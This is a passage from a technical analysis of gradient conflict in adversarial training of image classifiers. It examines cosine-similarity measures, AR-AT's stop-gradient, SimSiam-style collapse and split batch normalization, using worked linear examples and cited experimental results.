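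The cosine between the clean and adversarial gradients in a single layer can differ from the cosine over the whole network. Suppose that both gradients have length 10 in one layer, with a cosine of 0.3, and length 2 in another, with a cosine of −0.9. The inner products are 30 and −3.6, so the cosine over both layers is 26.4/104, or about 0.25, and a small step against either gradient lowers both losses. The plain average of the two layer cosines is −0.3, because it weights both layers equally even though the gradients are much smaller in the second.

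Batch size affects the measured conflict because a batch gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient over the whole training set. Noise that affects the two losses independently pulls the cosine between their gradients toward zero. Larger batches reduce this noise, so they should make a systematic conflict clearer.

### Three pairs of losses

Different papers use the term "gradient conflict" for different pairs of losses. Xue and colleagues compare the clean classification loss with the adversarial one. Waseda and colleagues add those two losses and compare the sum with an invariance loss on the network's internal representations.

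The third pair comes from robust fine-tuning, which adapts a network pretrained on a large dataset to a smaller task. *AutoLoRa* (Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli, 2023) compares the gradient of the clean classification loss with the gradient of a penalty on the divergence between clean and adversarial predictions. It uses only the gradients for the pretrained feature extractor, which is everything before the final classification layer. On a dataset of texture photographs, it describes the cosine similarity as "quite low" and concludes that the two gradients can be perpendicular or even conflicting.

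Another difference is that Xu and colleagues compute a cosine for each training image and then take the mean, which can differ greatly from the cosine of the batch gradients. For example, suppose one image has gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ for the two losses, and another has $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$. Both cosines are zero, but the average gradient is $(0.5, 0.5)$ for each loss, so the cosine of the batch gradients is 1.

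Even with the same weights, the same input and the same averaging, a result for one pair does not carry over to another. The linear classifier with one strong feature, 20 weak ones and a budget of 0.3 shows this. Its clean gradient is proportional to $-(1, 0.1, \dots, 0.1)$ and its adversarial gradient to $-(0.7, -0.2, \dots, -0.2)$. If the invariance penalty is the difference between the clean and adversarial scores, $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, its gradient points along $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. Setting $q$ and $q'$ to 1, as before, gives these cosines:

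| Losses compared | Work that uses a similar pair | Cosine in the linear example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and adversarial classification | Xue and colleagues | 0.24 |
| Summed classification and invariance | Waseda and colleagues | 0.04 |
| Clean classification and invariance | Xu and colleagues | −0.60 |

Only the last pair conflicts. The invariance penalty shrinks every weight, while the clean loss would increase them all. The adversarial loss shrinks the weak ones, so adding it to the clean loss removes most of the disagreement with the penalty. The order may differ in real networks, which use other penalties, but a paper that reports conflict should name the two losses it compares.

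### Conflict or unrelated gradients

Waseda and colleagues measured gradient conflict between their two losses in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Without stop-gradient on the invariance loss, the cosine similarity between the two gradients fluctuated around zero during training and averaged 0.06. More than 40% of the parameters had conflicting gradients. When they varied the batch size, this share was around 50% for each size and appeared to rise with larger batches. They conclude that the conflict extends across the whole input distribution, not just individual batches.

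However, two unrelated gradients would produce similar figures. The cosine between two vectors with $n$ entries pointing in random directions is zero on average and typically has a size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and about half of their entries have opposite signs. For the roughly 11 million weights of a ResNet-18, the typical size would be 0.0003. The measured cosine of 0.06 is much larger and positive, which suggests slight agreement. It could still be chance, because real gradients vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes larger accidental cosines possible.

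The share of parameters in conflict is harder to interpret because Waseda and colleagues don't specify what they count as a parameter. It could be a single weight or a whole tensor of weights, which PyTorch stores as one parameter (for example, all the filters of a convolutional layer). An earlier version of their paper refers to "neurons" in conflict and plots the mean and spread of the cosine across layers.

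A ResNet-18 has about 60 tensors. If the two gradients were unrelated, each tensor would have an even chance of a negative inner product, and the share in conflict would typically differ from 50% by about 6 percentage points, so a share of 40% or 60% would be unremarkable. If the share were counted over millions of single weights, it would vary much less by chance, and a figure between 40% and 50% would suggest that the signs agree slightly more often than they would at random. Whether the reported shares count tensors or single weights, they do not show more opposition than unrelated gradients would have.

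The batch-size experiment is also inconclusive, because unrelated gradients would give a share of about 50% at every batch size. A share that kept rising well above 50% as batches grew would be better evidence of conflict.

The two gradients can have opposite signs on almost all weights and still not conflict overall. In the linear example, they have opposite signs on 20 of the 21 weights, but their cosine similarity is positive.

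If the classification and invariance gradients are unrelated, they barely interfere. When two gradients are perpendicular, a small step against their sum lowers each loss as much as a step against its own gradient would.

A real conflict could also cancel out in the measurement. The part of the invariance gradient that flows through the adversarial representation $z'$ could agree with the classification gradient while the part through the clean representation $z$ opposes it, leaving a total close to zero. Waseda and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.68 when a stop-gradient removed the part through $z$, which fits this explanation, but that figure comes from a separate training run whose weights developed differently. A direct test would compute both parts at the same weights and compare each with the classification gradient.

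### Gradient length, μ and the margin

The cosine does not depend on the lengths of the gradients, although these determine how much harm a conflict does. A small step against $g_A + g_B$ raises loss A only if

$$\cos(g_A, g_B) < -\frac{\|g_A\|}{\|g_B\|}$$

With a cosine of −0.1, for example, loss A rises only if $g_B$ is more than ten times as long as $g_A$. The ratio of lengths matters for invariance losses because they often have large weights. Waseda and colleagues multiply theirs by 30 for ResNet-18 and by 100 for a Wide ResNet. For fixed model parameters, changing this multiplier doesn't change the cosine, but it can determine whether a step raises the classification loss.

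A projection takes both angle and length into account. If $g$ is the full gradient that training steps against, its projection onto the gradient of loss A is

$$p_A = \frac{g \cdot g_A}{\|g_A\|^2}$$

When $p_A = 1$, a small step lowers loss A as much as a step against $g_A$ alone would. When $p_A$ is zero, loss A stays the same, and when $p_A$ is negative, loss A rises. In the earlier two-weight network, with gradients $(3, 1)$ and $(-2, 1)$, the projection is 0.5 for loss A and 0 for loss B.

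Ye and colleagues use this projection to check whether their combined updates still lower the clean loss. In the last 50 epochs, the projection onto the clean gradient was negative in 22% of batches with the widest range they tested for the three gradients' coefficients, and in none with the narrowest.

The measure $\mu$ from Xue and colleagues also includes the lengths but, as noted earlier, it is tiny whenever both gradients are. Multiplying out its definition gives

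$$\mu = \|g_c\|\,\|g_a\| - g_c \cdot g_a$$

so the gradients conflict exactly when $\mu$ is larger than the product of their lengths. The measure can even fall while a conflict gets worse. If both gradients have length 1 and their cosine is −0.5, $\mu$ is 1.5. If the lengths later fall to 0.1 and the cosine to −1, $\mu$ is only 0.02. It has fallen by almost 99%, although the gradients now point in exactly opposite directions.

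This makes it hard to compare training methods by $\mu$. Xue and colleagues tracked it for ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and for several attacks used in training. They report lower values for their own method than for weighted sums of the two losses. For the two-digit logistic regression, they also plotted the gradient lengths and the angle separately, but for the neural networks they show only $\mu$, so the lower values could come from shorter gradients, better agreement or both. The learning rate can also affect $\mu$. In one run, $\mu$ fluctuated strongly between epochs 60 and 90, which they attribute to the high learning rate at that stage.

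Ye and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which applies to every comparison of gradient lengths and angles. Such comparisons relate the gradients to each other, but don't show how an update affects the classification margin. For a network with several classes, the margin $m$ is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A small step of size $\eta$ against a gradient $g$ changes the margin by about

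$$-\eta\, \nabla_\theta m \cdot g$$

Whether a training step grows or shrinks an image's margin depends on the gradient of that margin, which is different for each image. The loss is an average over the batch, so a step can lower it while shrinking the margins of some images, even if the clean and adversarial gradients point in exactly the same direction.

Another way to measure gradient conflict is to try each gradient's update separately and observe its effect. The method takes a trial step from the current weights against one gradient, at a tenth of the learning rate, and records how the margins of the batch's adversarial images change. It then restores the weights and repeats this for the next gradient. The trial steps leave the batch normalization statistics and the optimizer's momentum unchanged, so they do not disturb training.

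A trial step can overstate the gain in robustness, because the adversarial images stay fixed while the weights change. The margins on those images may improve even though a new attack on the changed network would succeed. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the measured response depends on the attack.

| Measure | Meaning | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine over all shared weights | Overall agreement in direction | It does not depend on length, and a value near zero can mean unrelated gradients or parts that cancel |
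| Average of the layer cosines | Typical agreement within a layer | Layers with tiny gradients count as much as the rest |
| Share of weights or tensors in conflict | How often the gradients oppose each other | Unrelated gradients give about 50%, and the size of each disagreement does not count |
| $\mu$ | Gradient lengths and disagreement combined | It falls when gradients shrink, even if they become more opposed |
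| Projection onto one loss's gradient | How fast the full update lowers that loss | It covers one loss at a time and holds only for small steps |
| Margin change after a trial step | Effect on the predictions for particular adversarial images | A new attack on the updated network may still succeed |

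## Choosing which side of the invariance loss to stop

The gradient of an invariance loss moves a clean representation $z$ and an adversarial one $z'$ towards each other. AR-AT uses a stop-gradient to block the part that moves $z$ and keeps the part that moves $z'$. In a linear classifier with a squared distance, the blocked part directly opposes learning from clean images, which supports that choice, but this result depends on the distance used. In real networks, the stop-gradient makes the classification and invariance gradients align much more closely, but doesn't reliably improve accuracy on its own.

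### Two parts of one gradient

The shared weights affect the invariance loss through both representations, so the chain rule splits its gradient into a sum:

$$\nabla_\theta D(z', z) = \nabla_\theta D(z', \mathrm{sg}(z)) + \nabla_\theta D(\mathrm{sg}(z'), z)$$

AR-AT keeps the first term, in which $z$ is a fixed target and the gradient flows only through $z'$. It removes the second term, in which $z'$ is the target and the gradient flows through $z$, by putting a stop-gradient on $z$.

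Waseda and colleagues write the split as an average:

$$D(z', z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(D(z', \mathrm{sg}(z)) + D(\mathrm{sg}(z'), z)\big)$$

This holds for the loss values because a stop-gradient leaves values unchanged, so both terms on the right equal $D(z', z)$, and so does their average. It doesn't hold for the gradients. The full gradient is the sum of the contributions through $z'$ and $z$, while averaging the two stopped losses gives half that sum. In the one-weight network described earlier, the squared distance was 1, and the contributions through $z'$ and $z$ were 3 and −2, for a gradient of 1. The average of the two stopped losses is also 1, but its gradient is 0.5.

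The factor of one half changes the strength of the penalty but not cosine similarities. AR-AT multiplies $D(z', \mathrm{sg}(z))$ by the full weight $\gamma$, so at given weights the part it keeps is as strong as it was in the complete invariance loss.

Waseda and colleagues justify the choice of side with a single linear layer, where $z = W^\top x$ and $z' = z + W^\top \delta$, so the adversarial representation is the clean one plus the noise $W^\top \delta$. Moving $z'$ towards $z$ should "purify" the representation by shrinking this noise. Moving $z$ towards $z'$ would "contaminate" it, because the noise depends on a perturbation that can't be predicted from the clean image. In their slides, Waseda and colleagues call the removed term the source of the conflict.

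### A test in the linear classifier

The linear classifier from earlier allows an exact check. Its representation is the score $z = w \cdot x$. For a positive example ($y = 1$), the worst perturbation lowers every feature with a positive weight by $\varepsilon$. The example here has one strong feature and one weak one, $x = (1.0, 0.1)$, with weights $w = (1, 1)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The attacked input is $x' = (0.7, -0.2)$, so the score falls from 1.1 to 0.5. The invariance loss is half the squared distance between the two scores, and a few lines of PyTorch compute the update (the negative gradient) for each part.

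```python
w = torch.tensor([1.0, 1.0], requires_grad=True)
x = torch.tensor([1.0, 0.1])
z, z_adv = w @ x, w @ (x - 0.3)

def update(loss):
    return -torch.autograd.grad(loss, w, retain_graph=True)[0]

update(0.5 * (z_adv - z.detach()) ** 2)    # ( 0.42, -0.12)  kept by AR-AT
update(0.5 * (z_adv.detach() - z) ** 2)    # (-0.60, -0.06)  removed by AR-AT
update(0.5 * (z_adv - z) ** 2)             # (-0.18, -0.18)  complete loss
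```

The kept update is 0.6 times $(0.7, -0.2)$, so it points in the same direction as the update for the adversarial classification loss. The removed update is −0.6 times $(1.0, 0.1)$, so it points opposite to the update for the clean classification loss. Their sum shrinks both weights by the same amount.

This pattern holds for any weights and inputs in the linear model. Let $g = \varepsilon\|w\|_1$ be the gap between the clean and adversarial scores. The kept update is then $g\,yx'$ and the removed one is $-g\,yx$. The clean and adversarial classification updates are $q\,yx$ and $q'\,yx'$, where $q$ and $q'$ are again the probabilities of the wrong label. Adding the complete invariance loss with weight $\gamma$ to both classification losses gives the update

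$$(q - \gamma g)\,yx + (q' + \gamma g)\,yx'$$

while the version with a stop-gradient on $z$ gives

$$q\,yx + (q' + \gamma g)\,yx'$$

So the complete loss subtracts from the clean update. In the example, $q$ is about 0.25 and $g$ is 0.6, so even with $\gamma = 1$ the clean coefficient drops to about −0.35, and training unlearns the clean example. When Ye and colleagues gave the clean gradient a negative coefficient in a real network, clean accuracy fell. The stop-gradient prevents this by removing the subtraction.

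The same formula shows that the linear model can't explain why a stop-gradient would improve on a plain weighted sum. With the stop-gradient in place, the invariance loss only puts more weight on the adversarial classification loss, and a larger coefficient on that loss could do the same. In a deep network the invariance loss can do more, because it acts directly on inner layers and doesn't use the label.

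The linear model also shows how a strong conflict can exist even when the measured similarity is near zero. The table compares each part of the invariance gradient with the gradient of the summed classification losses. All weights are set to 1, as are $q$ and $q'$, as before.

| Part of the invariance gradient | Cosine with 1 weak feature | Cosine with 20 weak features |
|---|---|---|
| Kept (through $z'$) | 0.98 | 0.80 |
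| Removed (through $z$) | −0.99 | −0.78 |
| Both | −0.66 | 0.04 |

With 20 weak features, the complete invariance gradient has a cosine of only 0.04 with the classification gradient because it is the sum of one part that agrees strongly with that gradient and another that opposes it almost as strongly. Blocking the opposing part raises the cosine to 0.80 before any weight has changed. The near-zero similarity that Waseda and colleagues measured could result from the same kind of cancellation.

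### The gap can grow

In the two-feature example, the kept part of the invariance loss pushes the clean and adversarial representations apart, although the loss's name suggests it would bring them closer. A step of size $\eta$ along $(0.42, -0.12)$ raises the adversarial score by $0.318\eta$, towards the old clean score. But the same weights also produce the clean score, which rises by $0.408\eta$, so the gap widens by $0.09\eta$. This happens because the stop-gradient treats $z$ as a constant when computing the update, but $z$ still moves when the update changes the weights.

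Whether this happens depends on the input. In the linear model with positive weights, the kept part widens the gap if the average feature strength exceeds the budget. Here the average is 0.55 and the budget is 0.3. With four or more weak features of strength 0.1 beside the strong one, the average would drop below 0.3, and the kept part would narrow the gap.

The gap can widen without making the classifier less robust, because the attack changes the prediction only if the gap is larger than the clean score. The ratio of the two therefore matters more than the gap itself. At the start, the gap is 0.6 and the clean score is 1.1, a ratio of 55%. If training followed only the kept part, the weights would move from $(1, 1)$ to $(4.5, 0)$, and the classifier would ignore the weak feature. The gap would grow to 1.35 and the clean score to 4.5, lowering the ratio to 30%. The complete invariance loss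 would shrink both weights at the same rate, which would lower the penalty by making all scores smaller but leave the ratio at 55% and not improve the predictions.

This example supports the idea of purification in a relative sense, because the kept part reduces the attack's influence compared with the signal, while the removed part increases it.

The gap also grows in real networks. Waseda and colleagues tracked the Euclidean distance between clean and adversarial features in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and it increased over time under every training method they tried, including standard training. The distance was larger with the stop-gradient than without. They attribute this difference to a weaker penalty, since the stop-gradient removes one of the two terms that pull the features together. The linear example suggests the remaining term may also contribute. The training loss they used doesn't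 penalize the length of feature vectors, so longer vectors could also increase the distance.

### Cosine distance

AR-AT uses the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity of $z$ and $z'$. This equals half the squared distance between the two vectors after scaling each to length 1. Multiplying either representation by a positive constant leaves the loss unchanged, so a network can't lower it just by making its features smaller.

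According to *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama et al., 2025), the gradient of the cosine similarity with respect to a representation $z$ is perpendicular to $z$, so a step applied directly to $z$ can rotate it but never shorten it. The gradient's size is $\sin\phi / \|z\|$, where $\phi$ is the angle between the two representations being compared, so longer vectors get smaller gradients at a given angle. Length therefore affects how quickly the angle changes, even though it doesn't affect the loss.

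The effect that dominated the linear test, shrinking the weights, is thus absent from AR-AT. We can repeat the test with cosine distance by using as the representation the vector of products $(w_1x_1, w_2x_2)$ that the classifier adds up to get the score. The score itself won't work, because the cosine distance between two numbers of the same sign is always zero. With the same input and weights as before, the vector is $(1.0, 0.1)$ for the clean input and $(0.7, -0.2)$ for the attacked one.

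The kept update is now about $(0.10, -0.10)$ and the removed one about $(0.04, -0.04)$. Both raise the strong weight and lower the weak one, and both have a positive inner product with the clean classification update. The part that AR-AT would remove does not cause conflict here, and blocking it only weakens the penalty.

If the second feature has a strength of 0.5, the attack weakens it to 0.2 but doesn't reverse it. The kept update then raises the second weight and lowers the first. This opposes both classification updates, while the removed update agrees with both. Squared distance gives the opposite result.

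A two-feature example is weak evidence of which case is typical of a deep network, but it shows that the structure of an invariance loss alone doesn't justify stopping $z$. For the cosine distance, the choice of side needs support from experiments.

### Updates that follow no single loss

Ordinary gradient descent follows the slope of a fixed function of the weights, and small enough steps lower that function. With a stop-gradient, each step follows the slope of the distance to a frozen target. The target changes after every step, so there may be no single function that all the steps lower.

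A simple test can rule out such a function. If two numbers $G_1(w_1, w_2)$ and $G_2(w_1, w_2)$ are the slopes of the same smooth function, then $G_1$ must change with $w_2$ at the same rate as $G_2$ changes with $w_1$, because both rates are the same mixed second derivative. In the linear example with squared distance and positive weights, the gradient of the kept part is

$$G = -0.3\,(w_1 + w_2)\,(0.7, -0.2)$$

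The first entry of this gradient changes by −0.21 per unit of $w_2$, and the second by 0.06 per unit of $w_1$. Because these rates differ, no function has this gradient. For the complete invariance loss, both rates are 0.09. Adding the classification losses doesn't remove the difference, because the two rates are equal for their gradients too.

In *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025) used the same symmetry condition to prove that, except for special data, stop-gradient updates are not the gradient of any smooth function. Their proof covers smooth networks with a linear last layer, trained without labels to predict the representation of one view of an image from that of another, using a squared distance and a stop-gradient on the target. It confirmed a conjecture from *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), which introduced BYOL,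 a method whose targets come from a slowly updated copy of the network.

This makes convergence harder to guarantee. When Ponce and colleagues trained networks on video for 300,000 steps, training did not appear to converge with either the stop-gradient or the slowly updated copy, although accuracy on a later classification task rose for part of the training.

The points where the updates vanish also need study, because they may not be minima of any function. Goldstein, Uppal and colleagues (2026) study these points for image-generating networks in *Flow Map Learning via Nongradient Vector Flow*. In a one-dimensional example with a true standard deviation of 1.0, an existing method, Meanflow, ends up near 0.41 without its stop-gradient. With the stop-gradient, the updates vanish only at the true values. They prove a similar guarantee for their own method but caution that not every use of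 a stop-gradient has this property. Waseda and colleagues' argument for AR-AT concerns the direction of individual updates, which doesn't determine where training ends.

### The origin in SimSiam

AR-AT's stop-gradient comes from self-supervised learning, where it solves a different problem. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) introduced SimSiam, which trains a network on unlabeled images. SimSiam makes two random variants of each image, for example by cropping and changing colors, and trains the network to give them similar representations. The network could achieve perfect similarity without learning anything by outputting the same vector for every image. The stop-gradient is used to prevent this failure, which is called collapse.

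SimSiam adds two components to prevent this. A small network called a predictor, $h$, transforms the representation of one variant, and a stop-gradient makes the other variant's representation a fixed target. The loss is symmetric, so each variant serves as the target once:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} D\big(h(z_1), \mathrm{sg}(z_2)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2} D\big(h(z_2), \mathrm{sg}(z_1)\big)$$

Chen and He tested the representations by freezing the network and training a linear classifier on its outputs to recognize the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Accuracy was 67.7% with the stop-gradient. Without it, the loss quickly reached its minimum, the outputs became constant, and accuracy was 0.1%, the level of random guessing.

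The stop-gradient isn't sufficient alone, however. Removing the predictor $h$ also reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Chen and He explain this with the decomposition above. Without $h$, the two halves of the symmetric loss add up to the ordinary gradient multiplied by one half, so the stop-gradient doesn't change its direction. This argument doesn't explain why a version that always stopped the same side also failed without a predictor.

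The choice of side also matters in SimSiam. In *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built a mirrored version in which the gradient flows through the target and stops before the predictor. The mirrored version collapsed and scored 1% accuracy, while their version of SimSiam reached 66.62%. This comparison is about which side of the predictor receives the gradient. It provides no evidence on whether a clean or an adversarial representation should be the target, because SimSiam's two augmented views of an image are interchangeable.

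Researchers only partly understand why SimSiam avoids collapse. Chen and He suggest that it behaves like a method that alternates between updating the network and updating a stored target for each image, but they say that this doesn't explain why it avoids collapse. Theorists have proved more about linear networks. *Understanding self-supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (2021) proves that the stop-gradient is essential, and Ponce and colleagues show, under weaker assumptions, that training always collapses if it uses neither a stop-gradient nor a slowly updated copy of the network.

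In the first version of the AR-AT paper, released in February 2024, Waseda and colleagues applied this explanation to adversarial training. They attributed the gradient conflict to the existence of "collapsing solutions". Since constant outputs are perfectly invariant, the invariance loss might push the network towards representations that no longer distinguish the classes.

But adversarial training uses labels, so the classification losses strongly penalize a full collapse. A network with constant outputs would have an average cross-entropy of at least 2.3 per image on ten balanced classes. The ResNet-18 trained without a stop-gradient reached almost 83% clean accuracy, so it did not fully collapse.

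The problem could still occur in part. In the early version, Waseda and colleagues report that the clean and adversarial features of the network without AR-AT's additions had a cosine similarity of 0.9985, compared with 0.9450 for AR-AT. Its classes were also less clearly separated in a two-dimensional plot. A value so close to 1 could mean that the attack barely changes the features, or that the features of all images point in nearly the same direction. Comparing it with the similarity between different images would show which. Either way, the network had lower robust accuracy than AR-AT despite its higher invariance.

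The final version, from January 2025, no longer mentions collapsing solutions. It relies instead on the argument that adversarial noise contaminates the clean representation. This explanation fits supervised training better because it doesn't require the network to approach collapse, which would keep it from predicting the labels correctly.

*Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE* (2022), on a form of self-supervised adversarial training, had already treated the two sides unequally without blocking either completely. It treats adversarial images as "inferior positives", which attract other images less strongly, and scales the gradient separately for each side. A stop-gradient is the extreme case, with a scale of zero on one side and one on the other. AR-AT could similarly multiply the part of the gradient it now removes by a number between 0 and 1, which would show whether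 a complete block is better than a partial one.

### Similarity and accuracy in the ablation

To see what each component contributes, Waseda and colleagues trained networks with and without the stop-gradient, and with and without split batch normalization, which gives clean and adversarial images their own normalization layers. The results below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, without a predictor. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between the classification and invariance gradients during training, and robust accuracy is accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

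| Stop-gradient | Split normalization | Similarity | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.06 | 82.93% | 48.89% |
| Yes | No | 0.68 | 82.47% | 48.57% |
| No | Yes | 0.14 | 84.35% | 51.34% |
| Yes | Yes | 0.59 | 85.51% | 51.46% |

Adding only the stop-gradient raised the similarity sharply but slightly lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy fell from 46.50% to 45.21%. The drop in clean accuracy is too small to show that the stop-gradient does harm, because an accuracy near 83% on 10,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.4 points, before counting the variation between training runs. But a large gain from removing the conflict should have been visible, and neither accuracy rose.

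Waseda and colleagues ran the comparison on two datasets with two networks each. Without split normalization, the stop-gradient improved both clean and robust accuracy in two of the four settings. With split normalization, it raised clean accuracy by 1.1 to 5.2 points in all four and changed robust accuracy by −0.2 to +1.3 points.

The benefit is therefore mainly in clean accuracy, and it is consistent only when clean and adversarial images have separate normalization layers. Waseda and colleagues suggest this is because the stop-gradient lets clean and adversarial features drift further apart, which makes it harder for shared layers to normalize both.

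Clean accuracy improved more than robust accuracy, which roughly fits the linear model with squared distance, because the stop-gradient in that model removes a term that works against the clean loss. But the model would also predict higher clean accuracy without split normalization, which did not happen on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

Similarity is a poor guide to which of these networks is best. The one with the highest similarity, 0.68, has the lowest clean and robust accuracy in the table. Split normalization alone raises the similarity by only 0.08 but improves clean accuracy by 1.4 points and robust accuracy by 2.5. Adding a predictor to the last network in the table lowers its similarity from 0.59 to 0.52 but raises its clean accuracy to 86.29% and its robust accuracy to 52.40%.

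The cosine similarity rises partly because the stop-gradient changes which gradient is measured. If the removed part opposes classification, removing it raises the similarity immediately, whether or not the network later learns anything better. Cosine similarity also does not measure interference in the forward pass, such as the mixing of statistics in batch normalization.

Very high similarity may even mean that the invariance loss adds little. In the linear model with squared distance, the kept part of its gradient is parallel to the adversarial classification update, so it adds no new direction to training.

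The similarity is more useful for checking where to put the stop-gradient. The direct test proposed earlier compares each part with the classification gradient at the same weights to find which part opposes classification. In the linear example with squared distance and 20 weak features, stopping $z$ gives a cosine of 0.80, and stopping $z'$ by mistake gives −0.78. A strongly negative cosine after adding the stop-gradient would suggest that it is on the wrong side, but a high cosine doesn't predict a more accurate or more robust classifier.

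## Normalization, predictor and the complete training step

AR-AT uses separate batch normalization layers for clean and adversarial images, and its stop-gradient improves clean accuracy consistently only when the layers are separate. Waseda and colleagues attribute this to the means and variances that the layers collect, but other experiments suggest that the layers' learned scale and shift matter more. AR-AT also includes a predictor, a small network that raises clean accuracy by a percentage point or two.

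### Separate layers for clean and adversarial images

In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) make the case for using separate normalization layers for clean and adversarial images. They trained ResNet-152, a much deeper relative of ResNet-18, on ImageNet with a budget of 16/255, and tested it with 2,000 steps of PGD aimed at a random wrong class. Training on adversarial images alone gave 39.2% robust accuracy, but adding clean images lowered it to 20.9%. With separate normalization layers, the network trained on both kinds of image reached 38.3%. With its clean layers, the same network classified 79.3% of clean images correctly, slightly more than a network trained only on clean images.

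Xie and Yuille attribute the problem to a mixture of two distributions. Suppose the activations in one channel have a mean of 0 on clean images and 1 on adversarial ones, with a variance of 1 in both cases. A batch with equal numbers of each has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1.25. After normalization, the clean activations center on −0.45 and the adversarial ones on 0.45. Using a separate normalization layer for each group would center both at zero.

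Waseda and colleagues accept this explanation and argue that the stop-gradient worsens the mixture by letting $z$ and $z'$ drift further apart. They also tracked how much the layers' running means varied during training. The variance stayed high with shared layers. With separate layers, it was lower for clean images and similar or lower for adversarial ones.

At test time, AR-AT sends every image through the adversarial layers, so nobody needs to know which images an attacker has changed. To see what the layers do, Waseda and colleagues also took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested it with the clean layers instead.

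| Normalization layers at test time | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 87.93% | 52.13% |
| Clean | 92.84% | 1.98% |

Both rows use the same convolutional filters, yet switching the normalization layers removes almost all of the robustness. To get the better figure from each row, a user would need a reliable way to detect attacked images.

This swap replaces the whole layer. It shows that normalization matters, but it doesn't show which part of the layer is responsible.

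### Statistics against scale and shift

Splitting a batch normalization layer duplicates both its statistics (the mean and variance) and its learned scale and shift. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) duplicated each pair separately in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an equal mix of clean and adversarial classification loss and no invariance loss. Where a network had two sets of statistics or two sets of scale and shift, the results below are for the adversarial set.

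| Statistics | Scale and shift | Clean, 8/255 | Ten-step PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 88.06% | 49.75% | 7.03% | 0.48% |
| Separate | Separate | 82.77% | 51.33% | 46.19% | 23.14% |
| Shared | Separate | 81.86% | 50.99% | 44.63% | 23.43% |
| Separate | Shared | 85.49% | 49.39% | 42.96% | 10.64% |

The PGD figure in the first row is clearly misleading. The fully shared network has the highest clean accuracy of the four and is within two points of the highest PGD accuracy, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is only 7%. A gap of more than 40 points between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy is a strong warning sign of masked gradients, although ten steps of PGD may also be too few. Xie and Yuille trained a shared-layer network with an extra penalty on the difference between clean and adversarial scores, and its accuracy was 48.8% after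 ten steps and 23.0% after 2,000.

This also casts doubt on the exception Xie and Yuille reported, that shared layers can be safe at a budget of 8/255. They cited earlier work that found the same on small datasets such as CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues used the same budget on CIFAR-10, and the network failed once the attack was strong enough.

Using separate scale and shift parameters nearly matches full splitting at both budgets, even though the statistics still describe a mixture of clean and adversarial images. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, had already found this for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues then deliberately swapped the statistics throughout training at a budget of 16/255, normalizing adversarial images with the mean and variance of clean ones and vice versa. AutoAttack accuracy was 22.40%, against 22.51% for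 the ordinary split network in that comparison. The small difference suggests that a layer doesn't need accurate statistics for each kind of image.

Zhang and colleagues also dispute that clean and adversarial images form two distant distributions. Xie and Yuille had found large differences between the statistics of the two sets of normalization layers. But each set applies its own scales and shifts in earlier layers, so even identical images would produce different statistics in later ones. When Zhang and colleagues used the same scales and shifts for both kinds of image, the statistics almost coincided. In a normally trained network, random noise of 16/255 moved the statistics about as far as an attack of the same size, although accuracy was 86.6% under the noise and zero under the attack.

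The same method explains the test-time swap. With the adversarial scale and shift, the network stayed robust even when the statistics were recomputed from clean images (46.55% under AutoAttack, against 46.19%). Robust accuracy was zero with the clean scale and shift, whichever images supplied the statistics.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on clean and adversarial images involves two tasks, clean accuracy and robustness, and that the network needs some separate parameters for each. To test this, they shared every normalization layer and duplicated only the final linear classifier, which has no normalization statistics. At 16/255, the adversarial classifier scored 16.50% under AutoAttack, compared with 0.48% for the fully shared network and 22.51% for split normalization.

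*DAT* (2024) provides further support. It trains on original images and on versions with altered frequency content, and normalizes each group separately. The means and variances of the two groups stayed close, but the learned scales and shifts differed widely. This is only indirect evidence about the split in AR-AT, because both groups in *DAT* contain clean and adversarial images.

At 8/255, the budget AR-AT uses, separate statistics alone recover most of the robustness, and the sum of clean and AutoAttack accuracy is about two points higher than with separate scale and shift alone. Separate statistics do clearly worse only at 16/255. So at 8/255, duplicating either the statistics or the scale and shift prevents the collapse, and the experiment can't show that one of them is the true cause.

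### What remains of AR-AT's explanation

Zhang and colleagues ran these comparisons without an invariance loss. Adding one at 16/255, in the form of a penalty on the divergence between clean and adversarial predictions, raised the shared-layer network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.48% to 23.60%, slightly above the split network's. AR-AT's ablation shows the same pattern at 8/255, where the ResNet-18 networks with shared layers still scored 45% to 47% under AutoAttack. Split normalization in AR-AT therefore adds a few points to an already robust network rather than preventing a collapse.

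An invariance loss may not be an adequate substitute for splitting, though. On ImageNet, Xie and Yuille's penalty on the scores raised the shared network's robust accuracy only from 20.9% to 23.0%.

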